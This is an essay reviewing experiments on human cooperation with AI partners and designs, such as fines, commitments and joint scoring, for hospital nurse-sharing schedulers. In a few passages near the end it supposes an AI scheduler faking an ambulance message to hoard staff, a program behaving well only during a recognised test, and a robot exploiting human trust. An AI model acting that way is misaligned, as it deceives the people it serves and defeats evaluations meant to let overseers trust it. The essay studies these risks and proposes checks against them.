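According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments with five games and found that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but exploited them more. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play two of the games and compared them with 604 participants from the American research.

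In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The first player therefore does better on average by trusting if the chance that the second player will share is above about 43 per cent. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone played once, for a bonus of up to about two dollars.

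Participants who faced an AI were told that its developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The AI actually chose at random, cooperating as often as human players had in the same role. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated.

| Decision | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
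| First player trusts | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player returns the trust | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The second player's decision is the most revealing because the partner has already cooperated, so fear of betrayal can't affect it. The only temptation is the 30 extra points. The American participants were willing to trust the AI, but most of them took advantage of it when it cooperated first. Better evidence of its reliability would not have helped, since they already knew that it had cooperated.

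The Japanese participants treated human and AI partners more alike than the Americans did. Those who exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among the Americans. Karpus and colleagues conclude that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. But Japanese second players returned an AI's trust 10 percentage points less often than a human's, and the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance. The data therefore support only the narrower claim that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

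One possible explanation, suggested by the guilt ratings, is that participants thought taking the AI's points hurt nobody. They could reasonably think so, because the description of the AI mentions points it can earn but no owner who would receive them. Becker and colleagues cite a study that fits this explanation, in which people played with more empathy when a robot would have its memory erased if it lost. But refusing to return a hospital scheduler's nurse would hurt the patients it tries to treat, even if the program itself felt nothing.

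### When the partner fails or cheats

People may also judge a breach of trust by a machine differently from one by a person. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 44 people and real money. The participant was a banker with $50, who could lend up to $13 in each of five rounds to a runner. The runner earned money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze, then decided how much to send back.

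For some participants, the runner was a person whom they had met and who then went to another room. For others, it was a small humanoid robot on the desk. Both were part of a deception, because the researchers had recorded the runner's actions in advance. In rounds 3 and 4, the runner let the banker down in one of three ways:

- **Ability.** It ran into buildings and searched areas that had no boxes.
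- **Integrity.** It performed well but sent back less than it had promised.
- **Benevolence.** It mostly collected red boxes, which earned money only for the runner.

The banker got the same amount back in all three cases. Similarly, when the scheduler promises ten nurses and sends five, whether the problem was transport or selfishness can't be told from the count. In this experiment, however, participants could see the reason.

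The reason made little difference. Bad running lowered ratings of the runner's ability more than cheating did, but ratings of its integrity and benevolence fell by similar amounts in all three cases. Participants also lent less after each type of violation, with no reliable difference between the types. When the runner behaved well again in round 5, the ratings rose but didn't return to their earlier level.

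After the violations, people lent more to the robot than to the human, possibly because they didn't think a robot could really betray them. There was also a hint that promise-breaking damaged a human's reputation for integrity more, while poor running damaged the robot's more, but this result was not statistically significant. With two kinds of partner and three kinds of violation, each group had only about seven people, and Alarcon and colleagues say that the sample was too small. The similar reactions to incompetence and selfishness therefore don't show that people can't tell them apart. Alarcon and colleagues add that a robot that keeps money may have confused participants, since robots have no use for it.

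### Advice from a partner with other goals

Unlike these experiments, Jessica Lee's master's thesis, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (2024), supervised by Erin Chiou, directly varied the partner's goals. The 132 participants each imagined being a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had separate scores from 1 to 5 for profit, severity of illness and relationship with the doctor.

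Participants had two goals: to make the overall total as high as possible, and to choose patients whose relationship points added up to at least 10 more than their profit points. They lost 10 per cent of their score for each point short of that target. After choosing, participants saw the totals from a collaborator's selection and could accept it in place of their own. Lee described the collaborator as a person or an automated system, but it was fictional and its answers were fixed. The aligned version met both goals, while the misaligned one had an equally high total but missed the target.

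Of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator, 39 accepted its selection, while none of the 66 with a misaligned collaborator did. Accepting the misaligned selection also meant accepting its penalty, so a participant who ignored the collaborator's goals and looked only at the numbers would have rejected it too. This makes the result weaker evidence for the importance of shared goals than the large difference suggests. Separating the effect of goals from the effect of bad advice would require a collaborator with different goals that sometimes recommended a selection that served the participant just as well.

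When the collaborator was aligned, 24 participants delegated to the human and 15 to the automated system. Lee reports no reliable difference, but her test compares only those two counts and leaves out the participants who did not delegate. If each group had 33 people, a test that includes everyone puts the difference just inside the usual limit for statistical significance. Some participants said they had accepted the human's selection to spare the collaborator's feelings or help the collaborator's chances of promotion. This concern, like the guilt in the trust game, depends on believing that a real person is affected.

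Lee had matched the aligned collaborator to her instructions, so its goals could still differ from those of a participant who rejected them. Forty-two people adopted goals of their own, and 38 of these put the sickest patients first, often because they thought a doctor should. On average, they gave up about 7 of a possible 153 points. A hospital that installs a scheduler could make the same mistake by matching it to official targets that the staff don't accept.

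Other evidence on shared goals and values is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research in which people played less competitively with a robot that expressed moral values. *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams*, a summary of a project on teams of people and AI, describes an online game in which players can drain a shared resource for their own benefit. Cooperation was stable when teammates' motives matched at the start. In teams whose motives stayed misaligned, even cooperative players eventually received low trust ratings. The summary gives no figures, so the strength of these effects is hard to judge.

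### When ChatGPT decides for a real person

If people exploit machines only because nobody gets hurt, they should treat a machine better when it represents a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in pairs. ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, but that player still received the winnings.

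Sometimes chance determined whether ChatGPT made a player's decision, and sometimes the player chose to delegate it. Either way, the other player gave two answers, one for a partner who decided personally and one for a partner whose decision ChatGPT made. The partners and payments were real. The table gives the average results for four of the games.

| Game | What the figure counts | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
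|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | First players who trusted | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Players who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Players who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game | Players who made the most common choice | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People offered about 6 per cent less when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept. In the trust game, people who had been trusted also returned about 8 per cent less if ChatGPT had decided to trust them. Their partner could not betray them at that point, so distrust can't explain why they were less generous to a real person whom ChatGPT represented.

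The coordination game needs a different explanation, because players gain nothing by failing to match each other's choices. People probably found it harder to guess what ChatGPT would choose. Participants who found AI decisions hard to predict also lost more when they played with ChatGPT. Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the loss, so familiarity alone may not solve the problem.

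Dvorak and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT represent its player better by having players answer seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Partners knew about this and thought the personalised decisions matched the player somewhat more closely, but they didn't treat ChatGPT any better.

The effect disappeared when people didn't know who was deciding. In one version, players could delegate to ChatGPT without their partners finding out, and did so 41 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent when partners would know. Partners expected some delegation but behaved much as they did towards a known human. They scored 0.71 on an index of how far their choices raised payoffs, compared with 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards a known AI. If they had reacted in proportion to the chance of facing ChatGPT, the index would have fallen by less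 than 0.02, which is hard to detect, but it didn't fall at all. In a separate test, 647 people could tell human decisions from ChatGPT's only when they also read the reasons given for them.

The design may exaggerate how people react to knowing that they are playing with an AI, because anyone who has to give one answer for a person and another for ChatGPT may feel that the two should differ. The games also consisted of single decisions, whereas someone who works with a language model for months can learn how it behaves and respond to its failures.

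### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree about whether people treat machines worse than they treat other people, partly because participants had different roles. In the studies by Razin and Feigh and by Alarcon and colleagues, participants only decided whether to trust the machine. Exploitation shows up most clearly when participants decide what to give back after the machine has entrusted them with something.

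Repetition also affects how people cooperate with machines. In Wu's coin game, people returned coins to a supposed robot as often as to a supposed human, while the American participants in the single trust game did not. In a repeated game, a player who keeps a partner's coins risks retaliation in the next round, whether the partner is a human or a robot, so even a selfish player has a reason to return them. In line with this, *Cooperating with machines* describes a learning algorithm, S#, that established cooperation with people in five repeated games. Good behaviour towards a machine over many rounds therefore doesn't show how people would treat it in the last one.

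Whether a real person receives the machine's winnings may also matter. In the American trust game, fewer than half as many people returned trust to an AI as to a human. When a real person received ChatGPT's winnings, people gave back only about 8 per cent less than they gave a human. But these results are hard to compare, because one is a number of people and the other an amount of money. The experiments also differed in many other ways, including what participants knew about the machine. An experiment that varied only who received the machine's winnings would be much better evidence.

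The results on trust differ in direction as well as size. People trusted the AI in the American and Japanese games at least as often as they trusted a human, but they trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted a human. Karpus and colleagues told participants that developers were making the AI sensitive to outcomes in the way people are, which may have reassured them. Dvorak's participants had to rely on their existing views of ChatGPT, and they rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people.

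The ChatGPT experiment is the closest match for machines that act on someone's behalf, so it deserves the most weight. It suggests that a real beneficiary may reduce people's reluctance to cooperate but doesn't remove it. But the sums in most of these games were small. A person who takes an extra 30 points (about 60 cents) from a program might act differently if the program were asking for a surgeon, or if their own patients were waiting.

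## Designing joint tasks so that cooperation holds

A health authority that sets up two hospital schedulers can't count on people being generous to a machine, or on the machine's owner being generous to them, but it can change the task. It can change the nurse-sharing table by adding a fine, removing a choice or rewarding each hospital for the other's patients. It can also leave the payoffs alone and change what the person and the agent can see of each other and how they can influence each other.

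### Fines for keeping a nurse

Suppose the authority fines any hospital that keeps its nurse, and each hospital considers the fine as bad as losing f patients. Sharing still brings 5 patients if the partner shares and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping now brings 6 − f if the partner shares and 3 − f if it doesn't. If f is greater than 1, the fine removes the temptation to exploit a partner that shares. If f is greater than 3, it also removes the fear of sharing alone, which makes sharing dominant.

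With a fine f between 1 and 3, the table is a stag hunt. The person then does at least as well by sharing as by not sharing if they think the probability that the agent will share is at least (3 − f)/2.

| Fine, in patients | Temptation | Fear | Lowest probability at which sharing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | No probability is high enough |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
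| 4 | −3 | −1 | Sharing always pays |

In the last row, the schedulers share even if they don't trust each other, so the hospitals treat 10 patients. They still have to trust the authority to collect the fine, and the fine must apply to both sides. If only the agent's hospital faces a fine, the agent shares, but a selfish person keeps their own nurse and treats 6 patients.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the threat of a penalty. In the coin game that Becker and colleagues ran, far fewer people returned the neutral robot's coins in the last round, when it could no longer retaliate. But a fine on a hospital will affect its program's choices only if someone includes the fine in the program's objective, or if the program learns from results that include the fine.

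Fines also require monitoring. If an inspector catches a quarter of the hospitals that keep their nurses, the fine has to exceed 12 patients to have the same effect as a fine of 3 that is always imposed. Inspectors also make mistakes, such as fining a hospital whose nurse set out but got stuck in traffic. If they catch three quarters of the hospitals that keep their nurses but also fine a quarter of those that share them, only half of the fine acts as a deterrent, so it has to exceed 6 patients.

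The checks also take up staff time. Sharing brings each hospital 2 more patients than keeping, so paperwork that reduces each hospital's total by 1 patient uses up half the gain. And when the fine is heavy, the schedulers can learn almost nothing from a partner's record of sharing about how it would behave without the fine.

### Removing the option to keep

If the neighbouring hospital installs a scheduler that can only share, the person has nothing to fear from it but is still tempted to keep, because keeping gets them 6 and sharing gets them 5. This temptation is a real danger, since about two thirds of the American participants in the trust game took advantage of an AI that had already trusted them.

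A conditional commitment works better. Suppose the agent's program lends its nurse if and only if the person's nurse has already left. The person now gets 5 by sharing and 3 by keeping the nurse. Without the commitment, lending first made sense only if the person thought the agent was at least 60 per cent likely to share.

The authority could also require both sides to use software that releases either both nurses or neither. This removes the two outcomes in which only one side lends a nurse. A scheduler that offers its nurse then gets 5 if its partner does the same and 3 otherwise, while one that makes no offer always gets 3. Neither scheduler gains by withholding its offer, so two selfish schedulers that distrust each other can still swap nurses.

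Such a rule works only if both hospitals need help at the same time. In Chiou's microworld, the rushes alternated, so one hospital had to lend well before the other could repay. Her experiments did not test fines or binding commitments, so the case for both is based on the payoffs rather than on trials with schedulers.

A commitment can also hold when it shouldn't. An agent committed to lending its nurse will send the nurse away even when a crash victim is on the way and the nurse would do more good by staying. The designers can allow exceptions for emergencies, but then someone has to check whether the emergency was real, which brings back the work of monitoring.

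### Scoring the hospitals together

The National Academies committee suggests interdependent performance measures, which would raise the alignment weight a. Raising a removes temptation first, but some fear remains until a reaches 1.

Joint measures and fines can therefore complement each other. With both in place, sharing is dominant once the fine exceeds both 1 − 5a and 3 − 3a. If each hospital gives the other's patients half weight, a fine of just over 1.5 patients is enough, half the fine needed without a joint measure.

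A joint score can also hide an idle partner, as in *Overcooked*, so the authority would need to record who lent what as well as the total.

The committee offers its suggestion as a judgement and reports no trial of it with AI agents. Deutsch's research on cooperative rewards supports the suggestion for people. A designer can write the weight into a program's objective, but the staff who work with the program may still care only about their own patients.

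### Seeing and steering the agent

Other remedies concern how people and automation interact. *How to make automated systems team players* (2002) argues that designers should build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means that people can see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can influence it. The paper also argues that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate little.

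Both properties help with matching. A person who can see that the scheduler has booked the handover for 11.40, and can move it to noon, doesn't have to guess. The crew at Nagoya had no direct alert to the stabiliser's position and could not disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the control wheel.

Directability helps less when goals conflict. If the person can order the agent to release its nurse, the agent can no longer exploit the person, but the person can take that nurse and keep their own. Then the person's hospital treats 6 patients and the other treats none. Johnson and Bradshaw (2021), whose definition the National Academies chapter adopts, describe directability as each party's ability to influence the other. For the schedulers, this might mean that either can ask for a nurse and must be given a reason if refused, or that both must approve a one-sided loan.

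An agent doesn't always need to explain its reasoning. The committee points out that people work in teams with animals, which don't share their mental models or ways of communicating. A shepherd can direct a dog without an explanation of why it turned left. The committee lists directability as a subject for research, so how much it adds to trust or cooperation remains an open question.

### Responding to the person

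Responsivity is a broader idea from Erin Chiou and John Lee (2021), who define it as "the degree to which the automation effectively adapts to the person and situation". A responsive scheduler might detect that the person has missed a patient in the corridor, or wait until a rush is over before requesting a nurse.

Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee have tried to make this measurable. Their team listed 15 known problems in work with machines and grouped them under five criteria. Roughly, Chiou and Lee ask whether the machine:

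- has the resources for its job and admits when it doesn't
- anticipates what the person needs or will miss
- makes clear who does what
- keeps track of changes around it
- puts shared goals before local ones

They then searched the literature, found 2,981 relevant titles and prioritized 315 for full review. They found support for every criterion, though some of the underlying items, such as feedback, had more support than others.

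Most of these criteria concern matching. For example, helping a person notice a waiting patient improves the timing of their work but has little to do with whether either party would gain by defecting. The last criterion does concern conflict, because it limits the machine's incentive to defect. It may also ease the person's fear if they believe the machine meets it, but none of the five criteria gives a selfish person a reason to share.

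The first tests are small. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turned the items into a rating form called MATRIX. In a survey, people gave a machine higher scores for tasks that suited it than for tasks that didn't. The team also designed an experiment in which 110 people search hundreds of news documents for signs of a terrorist threat, with help from either a more responsive or a less responsive language model.

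In the pilot, the more responsive version scored higher and its ratings varied less, which suggests that the form can detect a difference the designers built in. This isn't evidence that responsivity makes people cooperate, because the person and the language model both only need to find the threat. Some participants also appeared to copy and paste their answers.

### Making restraint visible

A person may give an agent little credit for holding back, as happened in Chiou's reciprocal-exchange experiment. A short message such as "Doctor free, not sent because you need a surgeon" could help. If the agent refuses a loan, it could show that an ambulance is twenty minutes away. Such messages address fear by giving the person some evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

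People don't always read a signal as its designer intended. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) describes an experiment by Zonca and colleagues in which people and a humanoid robot made perceptual judgements, then signalled how much they trusted each other's judgements. The robot was extremely accurate, but when it signalled high trust in its partners, they didn't learn from it, apparently because they took its trust in them as a sign that it was incompetent. In another study the paper describes, people were more willing to trust and work with a robot that blamed itself for joint failures.

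A hoarding scheduler can also display an ambulance that does not exist and treat a sixth patient as a result. The message is more useful if the person can check it later, for example in a log that shows when each ambulance arrived and who treated the patient.

### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Researchers often recommend calibrating people's trust to what the automation can do, and this is sensible for an alarm or an autopilot. Its benefit depends on whether the person and the machine make different mistakes, even when their goals don't conflict.

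Suppose a person and a program each predict which of 100 patients will need a surgeon, and each is right about 80. If they are wrong about the same 20 patients, they never disagree, so the person will be right about 80 no matter how often they follow the program. If they are wrong about different patients, they disagree about 40, and a person who knew which prediction to follow each time could be right about all 100.

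| Errors in common | Disagreements | Always follow one party | Right party in three out of four disagreements | Right party every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people guessed from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess they could switch to an AI's prediction, and half of them also saw how confident the AI was. Seeing the confidence level made people follow the AI more when that level was above 80 per cent, so their trust was better calibrated, but their final answers were no more accurate.

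People alone were right 65 per cent of the time, and the AI 75 per cent. The likely explanation is that cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so when its confidence was low, their own judgement was no better. Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation after the experiment and didn't test it by varying how much people's errors overlapped with the AI's. Giving some people a fact that the AI lacked didn't help either, though with nine people in each condition, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

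The National Academies chapter quotes Erin Chiou and John Lee, who cite this study, as saying that calibration "does not matter" when the two performance profiles are highly correlated. That is a little too strong. If a program is right about every patient the person gets right and ten more, a person who ignores it gets those ten wrong. The person needs to know that the program is better overall, but gains nothing from judging it case by case.

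Recent work on overlap between people's evidence and the AI's supports the same conclusion. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. People gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. In a simulation, correcting this raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8b. Llama was the weaker model, and its evidence also overlapped more with that of the people it helped, so the difference can't be attributed to overlap alone.

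Kong and colleagues also identify a case where too little trust is useful, because it protects people who don't notice that an AI's evidence overlaps with their own. If a person and an AI both rely on the same ambulance report, a person who treats the two opinions as independent counts the report twice. In the model, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate if the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence and gives that evidence full weight. If the person gives it half weight, this can happen only if they already have more than three quarters of it.

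Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that once two parties' errors are correlated enough, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better party alone. They note that in a review of 106 studies, the combination beat its best member in only 30 per cent of cases. Their result doesn't cover discussions in which the partners come up with a new answer.

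The National Academies chapter mentions that relying on a less accurate system can make sense if it frees the person for something more important, so matching reliance to reliability can be the wrong goal. People may also rely on a system out of obedience to authority or because time is short, according to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments. In one study it describes, assertive wording increased reliance without increasing trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, who surveyed attempts to calibrate trust, add that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what their results can show.

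When goals conflict, calibration can correct an exaggerated fear, but it leaves temptation as it was.

### Testing for cooperation

The National Academies committee proposed in 2022 that researchers classify their test environments by situation structure. In the alarm experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the machine had nothing to gain, while *Overcooked* is pure coordination and the coin game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Trust that rises with reliability in the alarm experiment may not increase cooperation in the coin game. The committee thinks sorting studies this way could explain some of the contradictory findings about trust, and it probably could. It would at least stop people from using a good score in *Overcooked* to predict whether an agent will lend a nurse when goals conflict.

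Situations are harder to classify on a real shift, where a loan that doesn't hurt the lender at 2 o'clock may create a prisoner's dilemma by 3. The committee also recommends field studies to find out which situations arise in a given job.

The paper also recommends that researchers measure cooperation, not just reliance. One way is a strain test, a situation in which a partner can help only by sacrificing some of its own interests. Lending a nurse meets this condition if patients are waiting, but not if the nurse is idle.

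The test is informative because making the loan hurts the agent's own hospital. Suppose the person thinks it equally likely that the agent's designers built it to help both hospitals or only its own. Both kinds of agent would lend an idle nurse, so such a loan leaves the person's estimate that the agent is built to help both at 50 per cent. If an agent built to help both makes a loan that hurts its own hospital nine times out of ten, and an agent built to help only its own does so one time in ten, a single such loan raises that estimate to 90 per cent.

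A selfish agent may also make loans that put it at a disadvantage if it expects repayment, so the best test gives the agent no reason to expect anything back. A program could also recognise a staged test and behave well only during it. A test on a real ward shouldn't harm patients, which fits the committee's request for measures that don't interfere with the work.

The coin game offers indirect evidence that passing such tests builds trust. The program returned coins it could have kept, and the people playing against it entrusted about two more coins per round by the time of the planned betrayal. But Wu and colleagues did not test a version in which the program lost nothing by returning coins, so people may have been responding to its reliability rather than its sacrifice.

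Researchers have taken up parts of this agenda. Chiou and Lee report that a US Navy workshop chose five priorities from the 57 research objectives in the National Academies report. The top two were better measures of team effectiveness and better test environments. Biswas and colleagues now count how often partners use each other's work, though neither partner in their game can gain by defecting.

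*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers questionnaires on how cooperative an AI seems, and argues that the right measure depends on how closely the partners' actions interlock and whether they will work together again. Such ratings should be checked against behaviour, since the *Overcooked* players rated their partners more favourably than the counts would support. No experiment yet seems to have put an AI partner through a real strain test and then had people decide how far to trust it.

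### Can designing for trust make people exploitable?

Much of this could also help a machine take advantage of people. A scheduler that predicts when a person will miss a signal can warn them, or it can time a selfish request for that moment. The robot that Losey and Sadigh studied brought one plate and left the rest to a person who trusted it. In their table-pushing simulation, accounting for the person's trust when planning lowered the robot's costs at every speed of human learning they tried. The slower the simulated person learned, the more moves the robot used to signal that effort was costly for it. But the person's costs fell too, so using someone's trust this way doesn't always hurt them.

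Defenders of trust research reply that the aim is trust justified by the machine's abilities and purpose. Lee and See asked designers for appropriate trust, not maximum trust. By that standard, a friendly voice that makes people lend more to a hoarding scheduler is a design failure, even if it raises trust ratings.

This is a good answer to the charge that trust research is about persuading people. It is less reassuring about products, because a company that earns a fee for each patient at the neighbouring hospital gains from people's trust even when that trust is unwarranted. A log that people can check helps, and so does limiting what they lose when they are wrong.

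Suppose the person lends a nurse first, and if the agent then keeps its own nurse, its hospital has to pay for temporary staff who can treat 3 patients at the person's hospital. The person gets 5 if the agent shares and 3 if it doesn't, which is the same as they would get by never lending. The agent's hospital gets 5 if the agent shares and, after paying, 3 if it doesn't. A person who is too trusting loses nothing under this rule, as long as somebody makes the agent's hospital pay.
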